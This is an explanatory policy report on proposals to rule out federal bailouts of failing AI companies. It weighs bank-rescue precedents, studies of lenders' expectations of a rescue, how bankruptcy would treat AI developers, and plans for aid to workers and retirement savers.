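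A promise of no bailouts held only in part when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. Regulators closed the bank on a Friday, with more than 90 percent of its deposits above the insurance limit. On Sunday morning, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen told CBS that the government would not bail out the bank's owners and investors as it had done for big banks in 2008, though she said officials were concerned about depositors. That evening, regulators announced that every depositor would have access to all their money on Monday.

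Yellen had kept her promise as she worded it, because the bank's owners still lost their money. But uninsured depositors are also creditors, and because the limit on deposit insurance was set in law, they could have known in advance that they might lose money. The government waived the limit over a weekend because it feared that depositors would run from other banks.

The American Prospect's *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026), an opinion article that opposes any AI bailout, calls the 2023 rescue of depositors almost certainly the fastest major federal bailout in history. It names David Sacks, then a venture capitalist, among those who pressed for it. Two and a half years later, Sacks promised on X that AI companies would get no federal bailout. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since he could favor protecting depositors and still let an AI developer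 fail. But lenders trying to guess what officials will do in a panic may give more weight to the 2023 rescue than to his promise.

AIG and Silicon Valley Bank suggest that a promise to let shareholders lose money is much easier to believe than a promise to let lenders lose money. The record gives lenders some reason to expect better treatment than an AI company's owners, and a resolution that mentioned only wealthy investors could leave that expectation in place. The expectation matters because lenders decide how much the company can borrow.

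### What bank lenders believed after 2010

Economists can use market prices to estimate how likely lenders think a government rescue is. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) did this for the largest American banks in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*. They modeled what each bank is worth to its shareholders and creditors, and fitted the model to financial statements and the prices of the bank's debt, shares and share options. Share and option prices help show how close investors think a bank is to insolvency, while debt prices also reflect how much creditors expect to lose if it becomes insolvent. If share and option prices suggest that a bank is risky but it can still borrow at low interest rates, its creditors are probably counting on the government.

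The American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) summarizes the results for six banks: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. Before the crisis, prices implied only about a 5 percent chance that the government would let an insolvent bank's creditors take losses. That chance rose to around 10 percent after the crisis and later to as much as 20 percent. On average, creditors still put the probability of a rescue at about 87 percent.

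This seemingly small change made borrowing much more expensive. After allowing for differences in insolvency risk, Berndt and colleagues found that the banks' wholesale debt, raised from markets instead of ordinary depositors, cost roughly 170 percent more than before.

An example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of becoming insolvent each year, and its creditors would lose half their money without a rescue. If the creditors are 95 percent sure of a rescue, their expected loss is 0.05 percent a year. If they are 87 percent sure, it is 0.13 percent, or 160 percent more. When creditors are almost certain of a rescue, even a little doubt greatly increases the interest they need to cover their expected losses.

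That doubt might not prevent bad investments. If investors in the data-center project at the start of this section thought a rescue was 87 percent likely, they would still expect to gain about $16 million. Fifteen years of legally binding reform changed creditors' beliefs about bailouts by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points. A nonbinding statement would probably change them less, although AI lenders may have started with much lower expectations of a bailout than bank lenders, and so may be closer to the point where a small change would affect their decisions.

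The estimates also can't separate the effect of the Dodd-Frank Act from that of Lehman's bankruptcy. Lenders may have become more doubtful of rescues because Congress created a way to close large banks, or because they had just watched the government let one fail. They may also have learned from the crisis that they recover less from a bankrupt bank than they had thought, which would raise banks' borrowing costs even if lenders expected rescues as much as before.

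Other studies broadly agree that expectations of a bailout fell but did not disappear. The Financial Stability Board (2021) concluded that measures of moral hazard at the biggest banks had moved in the right direction, which suggested that investors found the reforms credible, but it acknowledged that gaps remained. Liberty Street Economics' *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), from the New York Fed's research blog, compared the largest banks with big nonfinancial companies and found that the hidden subsidy banks get from expected rescues had fallen in Europe and the United States, but not in Asian countries. Credit rating agencies also considered the American and European systems for closing banks more credible. This regional pattern is evidence that credible procedures change beliefs, since investors everywhere had lived through the same global crisis.

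The economist Martin Hellwig argued in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* (2021) that banks were still too big to fail and that the board had paid too little attention to the benefits of ample equity, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. A bank with ample equity needs to sell fewer assets after a loss, so its troubles are less likely to spread. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, reviewed earlier attempts to measure the cost of rescue expectations and found possible weaknesses in each one's methods. It also traced those expectations back decades before 2008, which suggests that lenders don't give them up easily.

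### Have AI bonds reacted?

No published report appears to link a move in AI bond prices to the House resolution, Schiff's article or his planned resolution. Lenders had already become more cautious by then. In September 2026, KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* reported that investors in highly rated corporate bonds were wary of AI-related companies but were bidding eagerly for traditional ones. In early October, Baird-Remba (2026), in *AI bond deluge tests credit market’s appetite*, reported that credit strategists blamed the caution on the volume of new AI bonds, which companies were issuing over several years and with little warning. Investors who already own a lot of AI debt may demand more interest to buy more of it, whether or not they expect a rescue.

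A reaction in November would also be hard to detect, because Schiff's article and the report of his plan came out amid the central bank warnings and the fall in technology shares.

A careful test would compare a weak company's bonds with its shares. A rescue usually does more for lenders than for shareholders, so if the promise made investors think a rescue was less likely, the bonds should fall further than the change in the share price would explain. The evidence would be stronger if this fall were larger at companies that depend on new loans than at Meta or Alphabet. If the test found nothing, lenders might never have expected a rescue, might not have believed the promise, or might not have noticed it.

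### Earlier votes against rescues

Congress has taken symbolic positions against rescues before. In March 2013 the Senate voted 99 to 0 for a budget amendment by the Democrat Sherrod Brown of Ohio and the Republican David Vitter. The amendment, which had no legal force, called for an end to the funding advantage that banks with more than $500 billion of assets enjoyed because investors considered them too big to fail. A month later Brown and Vitter introduced a bill that would have required those banks to rely much more on their owners' money. The bill, which would have cost the banks money, had nothing like the same support and never got out of committee.

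In January 2009, half of the $700 billion rescue fund was still unspent. The law let Congress block that half only if both chambers agreed. The Senate refused on 15 January, so the House's 270 to 155 vote to block the money a week later was symbolic. The new Obama administration used the fund.

Neither measure was a simple resolution like Schiff's, and both concerned banks or a general rescue fund rather than a single new industry. They still show how easily members can oppose bailouts when the vote has no practical effect.

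### The case for putting senators on record

Schiff's best argument is that a recorded position would make it politically risky to support a later rescue. Opponents could easily campaign against a senator who had voted against bailouts and then supported one. President George H. W. Bush faced such attacks after he promised in 1988 not to raise taxes and agreed to raise them in 1990, and he lost the next election. His example also shows that a politician may break a famous promise despite the risk.

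In the example of the failed data center, a rescue left the government $20 million better off. Officials would refuse if they valued the political harm from a rescue at more than $20 million, and investors who foresaw the refusal would not build the project. If the collapse threatened $300 million of damage to others, the political harm would have to exceed $240 million for officials to refuse. A resolution is therefore most likely to prevent a small rescue, such as one for a single indebted data-center operator. Letting that company fail could make lenders take the promise more seriously when a larger company got into trouble.

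Some evidence suggests that voters punish rescues. The American Prospect cites a 2010 analysis in which the statistician Nate Silver found that Democrats in Congress who had supported releasing the second half of the rescue fund suffered at the polls. Silver concluded that those who voted no "seem to have done themselves a big favor". The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the vote may explain only part of the gap in their results.

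The same article also cites a Pew Research Center poll in which 47 percent of respondents wrongly believed that the bank bailout began under Obama rather than under Bush, who signed it. If voters blame whoever is in power, a senator's earlier vote may matter less than Schiff hopes.

How the Senate adopted the resolution would also matter. A recorded vote would commit individual senators but would be harder to get than unanimous consent, which would give opponents little to quote later. The 13 Democrats sponsoring the House resolution have already made such a commitment by signing it. Manríquez notes that they did so six days before their party won the House, when they could not be sure they would soon have the power to act on it.

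The AI Now Institute's *Make Clear There Will Be No Bailout for AI Firms That Fail* recommends a similar message from Congress. That message could matter more for AI companies than for banks, because investors in a new industry don't have decades of rescues to go on. A clear early statement might shape their expectations before they are settled. In Farhi and Tirole's model, companies take more risk partly because they expect their competitors to do the same. A statement that led each company to expect more caution from the others could in principle lead all of them to take less risk, though Farhi and Tirole did not study such statements.

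Even a promise that Congress later broke could lead to a rescue on harsher terms. Members who had opposed bailouts would need something to justify changing their minds, as they did in October 2008. Suppose they agreed to cover only a quarter of the losses on the data-center project instead of half. Investors would then need a two-thirds chance of a rescue to go ahead, rather than a one-third chance. Lenders might find a promise of tough terms easier to believe than a promise of no rescue, and it could discourage risky projects just as much.

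### The case against

The strongest objection is that most of the people who might break the promise would not be the ones who made it. The Federal Reserve governors and the Treasury secretary, who would approve emergency loans, are not accountable to voters for a Senate resolution.

Senators could also get around the pledge by calling a rescue a loan program, a defense measure or protection for retirement savers, and many voters might accept that. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules because people notice when a government breaks them. A pledge against "bailouts" sounds simple, but when Silicon Valley Bank failed, officials promised no bailout, protected billions of dollars of uninsured deposits and still maintained that they had kept their word.

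Schiff's warnings of damage to the whole economy make the promise even less believable, because lenders who accept those warnings have more reason to expect a rescue.

A promise that lenders did believe would carry a different risk, because they would charge developers more interest. Suppose lenders see a 10 percent chance that a developer will default in the next year, and expect to lose 60 percent of their money if it does. With an even chance of a full rescue, they need about 3 percent in extra interest to cover their average loss. With no chance of a rescue, they need about 6 percent. For a company that has to refinance $50 billion, the difference is $1.5 billion a year. The higher interest would impose the discipline Schiff wants on new projects, but it could also cause the defaults he fears among companies with existing debts.

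The House might have avoided this problem by making its statement in 2023, before most of the borrowing. Congress could still reduce the problem by applying a binding limit only to new debt, but a general statement of opinion does not distinguish new debt from old.

Lenders could ignore the promise at first and be alarmed by it later. While money is plentiful, investors have little reason to study a Senate resolution. If a large AI developer then misses a payment, they might start to treat the resolution as evidence of how Congress would vote. Lenders could refuse to renew loans to sound companies as well as weak ones, and the Senate would come under pressure to abandon the promise just when people had started to believe it.

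## Bankruptcy and public aid in place of a rescue

If the government let an AI company fail, the company would most likely end up in bankruptcy court. Casar said in the Congressional Progressive Caucus press release that "A.I. companies that fail should go bankrupt" and that federal help "should go to workers and retirees". Bankruptcy can keep a useful business running under new owners while the old owners and lenders take the losses.

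### Chapter 11 and Chapter 7

A failing American company usually has two options, named after chapters of the Bankruptcy Code. In Chapter 11, it keeps operating while it negotiates with creditors over how much debt it will repay. In Chapter 7, a trustee takes over, sells everything and distributes the cash. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bankruptcy Basics* (2022), Chapter 11 rests on the idea that a company is worth more as a working business than in pieces. That is probably true of an AI developer, whose models lose value quickly without the staff who improve them, but it is less true of an operator whose main assets are chips that anyone can use.

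Filing automatically halts debt collection, so creditors can't sue over old debts or seize the company's chips unless the court allows it. The existing managers usually stay in charge, but the court can appoint a trustee in cases of fraud or gross mismanagement. According to U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11*, only the company can propose a repayment plan in the first 120 days, which the court can extend to 18 months. Creditors who stand to lose money then vote in groups. A group accepts the plan if supporters outnumber opponents and hold at least two thirds of the debt.

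The halt is weaker for a company that owns a single property and does little except operate it. Its lenders can generally foreclose after about 90 days unless it has filed a workable plan or started paying interest. A special-purpose vehicle that only owns a data center and collects rent could well fall under this rule, so its bondholders might take over the building long before the developer renting it had finished its own bankruptcy.

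A company in Chapter 11 can also abandon leases and contracts. This would matter a great deal to OpenAI, which has $750 billion of computing commitments. The landlord can claim damages, but the law limits them to between one and three years' rent, depending on how long the lease had left, plus any unpaid rent. If OpenAI abandoned a 20-year lease at $5 billion a year, the landlord would lose $100 billion of promised rent and could claim only $15 billion. There is no such limit for contracts that cover computing rather than buildings. Bankruptcy also wouldn't excuse a guarantor, so Nvidia would still owe whatever it had promised on the Ohio leases.

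Meanwhile the company needs cash. To attract new lenders, the court can let them be repaid before existing unsecured creditors or give them a claim on the company's property. Many companies then sell the whole business, free of its old debts, instead of reorganizing it, and such a sale can be very fast. In 2008 a court approved the sale of Lehman's American brokerage business to Barclays within a week of the bankruptcy filing, but Lehman's creditors waited until April 2012 for their first payments.

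### Who gets paid first

Secured lenders have a claim on specific property, such as a building or a set of chips, and collect first from the sale of that property. Unsecured creditors, who include most suppliers, share what is left, and shareholders come last. Creditors in a lower rank get nothing until those above them have collected in full, and creditors in the same rank share in proportion to what the company owes them.

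Suppose a bankrupt AI company owes secured lenders $30 billion and unsecured creditors $50 billion. The table shows three possible outcomes, in billions of dollars. It leaves out legal costs and the wages and taxes that rank ahead of other unsecured debts.

| | Collateral covers the secured debt | Collateral is worth only 20 | A new loan of 5 raises the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of all assets | 40 | 40 | 50 |
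| New lender receives | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Secured lenders receive | 30 | 23.3 | 30 |
| Unsecured creditors receive | 10 | 16.7 | 15 |
| Shareholders receive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the secured lenders recover everything and the unsecured creditors recover 20 percent. In the second, the chips backing the secured loans have lost much of their value. The secured lenders collect $20 billion from the chips and have to share the other $20 billion with the unsecured creditors, who recover more as a result. In the third, the company spends the new loan on salaries and computing, and a buyer pays more because the business still works. If the loan had not raised the price, the unsecured creditors would have recovered only 10 percent.

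People injured by an AI product are usually unsecured creditors too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would probably bankrupt most AI startups, leaving victims with only part of what they were owed. OpenAI and Anthropic now have enough money to survive a claim of that size, but many smaller developers don't. In the first case above, another $50 billion of injury claims would reduce every unsecured creditor's recovery to 10 percent.

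### Why banks take a different route

The Bankruptcy Code excludes banks and insurers from Chapters 7 and 11. As the Open Markets Institute points out, freezing a large bank's assets could keep depositors and other customers from their money for months or years. The FDIC therefore normally closes a failed bank on a Friday and reopens it on Monday, often under a new owner. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a plan for failed banks and AI companies from the progressive policy group New Consensus, counts more than 500 FDIC resolutions since 2008. State regulators handle failed insurers.

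The Dodd-Frank Act added a process for large financial groups called orderly resolution. The Treasury secretary can use it if an ordinary bankruptcy would threaten financial stability, but needs the same approvals as for the systemic-risk exception. If the company objects, a court has 24 hours to review the decision. The FDIC then removes the managers responsible and can move the sound parts of the business into a temporary bridge company, which keeps making payments. Shareholders and many creditors are left with claims on the old company and bear the losses. The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to run the bridge company, but it must repay the loan from asset sales and, if those fall short, from fees on creditors who received extra payments and on large financial firms.

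Speed matters because a bankruptcy filing doesn't stop everyone from collecting. The trading partners of a bankrupt financial firm can usually cancel derivatives and sell the collateral immediately, and many such sales together can push down prices for other firms. Orderly resolution makes those trading partners wait until the end of the next business day, which gives the FDIC time to transfer the contracts.

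Officials have never used this power, so nobody knows how well it would work. It also covers only financial companies, not AI developers or chipmakers.

The Open Markets Institute suggests an even faster method for financial firms, "speed bankruptcy", which immediately transfers ownership of an insolvent firm from shareholders to creditors. If a lender had the debts and assets in the first column of the table, its unsecured creditors would exchange their $50 billion of debt for all of its shares. The lender would then have $40 billion of assets and $30 billion of debt, so the shares would be worth about $10 billion. The creditors would recover the same 20 percent on paper without a hurried sale. But a creditor that needed cash that week would instead hold shares in a damaged lender, and might fail too.

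### What happens to the models

Courts have almost no experience with AI company bankruptcies. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) cites Builder.ai, whose parent filed for bankruptcy in June 2025, but that case mostly concerned alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about the company's technology.

An AI developer's main asset may be its model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. According to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, companies commonly protect weights as trade secrets, which requires reasonable efforts to keep them secret. A company that has dismissed its security staff may struggle to prove it made those efforts, and its weights would be easier to steal.

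Many startups build on another company's model under a license they can't transfer. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company can keep such a license for its own use without the owner's consent. According to Morgan Lewis, consent is required in the circuits that include California and Delaware, where an American AI company would be most likely to file. A startup that filed there could lose its product even if customers were still paying for it. OpenAI and Anthropic train their own models, so the risk to them is smaller, though they also depend on licensed data and software.

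New Consensus worries that a Chinese technology company could buy a failed developer's weights for a tiny fraction of what they cost to create. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which advises the president on whether to block such purchases, can already review bankruptcy sales. But in 2013 the government let the Chinese company Wanxiang buy most of A123 Systems, a bankrupt battery maker that had received federal grants, while an American buyer took the division that did military work. New Consensus would make the committee's review automatic for the most important AI companies. The review might not cover a buyer who wanted only a copy of the weights, without the business, and export controls would then be the main barrier.

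The Open Markets Institute would also stop the largest technology companies from buying failed competitors cheaply. If Google bid $40 billion for the company in the first column and the next-highest bid was $34 billion, blocking Google would cut the unsecured creditors' recovery from 20 to 8 percent.

### Customers, their data and safety work

A chatbot company may hold years of private conversations. If a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in a way that would break the privacy policy in force when it filed, bankruptcy law requires an independent privacy ombudsman and the court's approval. Baker Donelson describes how this worked for 23andMe, a genetic testing company that went bankrupt in 2025 with data on millions of people. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened, and the court approved a sale to a nonprofit affiliated with the company's founder. The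 court also held that state privacy laws still applied. The federal restriction protects customers much less if the privacy policy lets the company pass data to a buyer.

Customers could also lose the service. In Chapter 7 a company normally stops operating, and New Consensus warns that hospitals, banks and power grids could suddenly lose AI systems they rely on. A customer with a license to run the model on its own computers can often keep using it after the developer goes bankrupt. A customer that uses the model over the internet is in a weaker position because it is buying a service and may have no legal right to the model's weights.

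A developer that stayed open would need its suppliers to keep working with it. Under bankruptcy law, a utility can't cut off a customer merely for going bankrupt or leaving old bills unpaid, though it can demand a deposit. Law360's *If Your AI Vendor Goes Bankrupt* (2026) treats the status of AI vendors as an emerging question. If courts treated cloud computing as a utility, a bankrupt developer would have more time to find a buyer.

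Safety research has no special protection in bankruptcy. Managers can keep paying for it as an ordinary expense, but creditors may object to spending that doesn't raise the sale price. A buyer doesn't have to keep the old company's voluntary safety policies unless the sale contract requires it.

New Consensus proposes instead turning a failed developer into a public research institute modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The institute would study how models work and how to make them safe, and would give academic and nonprofit researchers access to the developer's model weights under safety rules. The government could also stop a failing company from deleting its models. That would preserve evidence and expensive research, but it could prevent staff from destroying a model they considered too dangerous to sell.

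### Four plans for aid

Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, makes the most detailed proposals for helping workers. In *After the AI Crash* (2026), he opposes bailouts but says the public should get something, such as shares, in return for any relief to companies. The table compares his plan with the other three.

| Plan | Who gets help | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
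| House resolution | Workers, poorer households, retirement savers, state and local governments | In a downturn, partly automatically | No estimate |
| Open Markets Institute | Workers, small businesses, retirees, utility customers, insurance policyholders | After a crash | No estimate |
| Ramzanali | Unemployed people, including gig workers, and researchers | After a crash, with preparations now | No total |
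| New Consensus | Customers and staff of failed banks and AI companies, researchers | As soon as an important company fails | Levies on banks and AI companies |

Ramzanali wants Congress to raise unemployment benefits, pay them for longer and cover gig workers. In 2020, similar changes cost $120 billion a month at their peak, when about 30 million people were claiming benefits, or roughly $4,000 a month per claim. At that rate, benefits for 9 million people, about the number who lost their jobs in the 2008 crisis, would cost $36 billion a month. He would also remove work requirements from food, housing, cash and medical aid. States can already request exemptions from some of these rules in areas with high unemployment, but an AI crash might hit certain occupations nationwide.

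His most ambitious idea is a digital version of the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of people during the Great Depression. It would hire unemployed software developers and designers to work for federal, state, local and tribal governments. Hiring 500,000 people at $100,000 each would cost $50 billion a year. The original programme was far larger, with a first appropriation equal to 6.7 percent of GDP, or more than $2 trillion in today's economy.

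Ramzanali also proposes that public laboratories buy data centers from bankrupt owners and offer researchers cheap computing. He would continue public funding for AI research that companies might drop. He warns that government bidders could push up auction prices, which would benefit the lenders. The public would also have to keep paying for new chips.

New Consensus proposes that a government agency take over an important AI company, wipe out the shareholders and assume the senior debt. It promises that this response "costs the public nothing", but assuming the debt could rescue lenders. If the company's assets were worth $20 billion and its senior debt was $30 billion, the agency would take on a $10 billion loss that the lenders would otherwise bear.

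Taxes on advanced chips and large training runs, and insurance premiums from AI companies, would pay for the takeovers. But these revenues would shrink in a crash, just when the agency needed them. The new institutes would also keep most of their staff at competitive salaries, so a developer that had been losing billions every quarter could keep losing billions under public ownership.

The group's figures for banks are also inconsistent. It expects a 0.05 percent surcharge on the largest banks' deposits to raise $15 billion to $20 billion a year. That would require at least $30 trillion of deposits, far more than all American banks hold. The surcharge would probably raise around $5 billion.

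### Would help come in time?

The first Works Progress Administration jobs came in 1935, almost six years after the 1929 crash. Even when Congress acted quickly in 2020, outdated computer systems delayed many unemployment payments. Ramzanali therefore wants to modernize those systems before a crash. This is one of the cheapest and most useful steps in any of the plans.

Automatic stabilizers, which the House sponsors favor, increase aid in a downturn without a new vote in Congress. Unemployment insurance already works this way, because total payments rise as more people lose their jobs. Congress could extend the idea to other benefits. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending money to households whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. If the low was 4 percent, payments would start at 4.5 percent.

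Such a trigger works best for people who lose their jobs early in a recession. It could miss retirees whose savings fall months before unemployment rises, or who lose a lot in a crash that causes few layoffs. Congress could add a trigger based on share prices, but prices often recover quickly, so the money might go out unnecessarily.

Bankruptcy may also be too slow for a panic. Open Markets Institute considers Chapter 11 adequate for technology companies that are solvent but short of cash. Chapter 11 can be quick if creditors agree on a plan before the company files. In 2009 CIT, a large lender to small businesses, arranged its plan in advance and spent less than six weeks in Chapter 11. The government lost the entire $2.3 billion it had invested in CIT during the crisis.

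An AI developer might not have time for such talks, or might not find a private lender to fund it during the bankruptcy case. General Motors couldn't find one in 2009, so the Treasury lent it about $30 billion to operate in bankruptcy. A government loan made under court supervision is safer for taxpayers than an ordinary rescue loan if it ranks ahead of the company's old debts.

### Protecting pension savers without rescuing investors

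The promise to protect retirement savings is the hardest to separate from a bailout. As Ramzanali points out, much of the money in private credit comes from pension funds, life insurers and the managers of 401(k)s, workplace retirement accounts whose value depends on the market. If the government covered a pension fund's loss on a data-center loan, it would create moral hazard by removing a risk the fund had accepted in return for higher interest.

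Retirement savers' current protection also varies widely by type of plan. A company that promised its workers a fixed pension must generally make up its fund's losses, and a federal insurer pays benefits up to a limit if the company can't. State and local governments usually cover shortfalls in their own pension funds, so taxpayers already bear much of that risk. People with 401(k) accounts bear their market losses themselves. Ramzanali notes that after the dot-com crash, seven in ten of these accounts had lost at least a fifth of their value.

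Paying savers directly would avoid propping up the funds, but without a limit, large investors could receive far more than small savers. If the government covered half of every loss and accounts fell by 20 percent, someone with $50,000 would receive $5,000 and someone with $2 million would receive $200,000. A limit of $10,000 per person would leave the first payment unchanged and cut the second to $10,000. Most of the money would then replace modest savings, and large investors would have little reason to take more risk. Even with the limit, payments to 30 million savers could cost up to $300 billion. The Congressional Progressive Caucus's summary of the House resolution doesn't propose a per-person limit.
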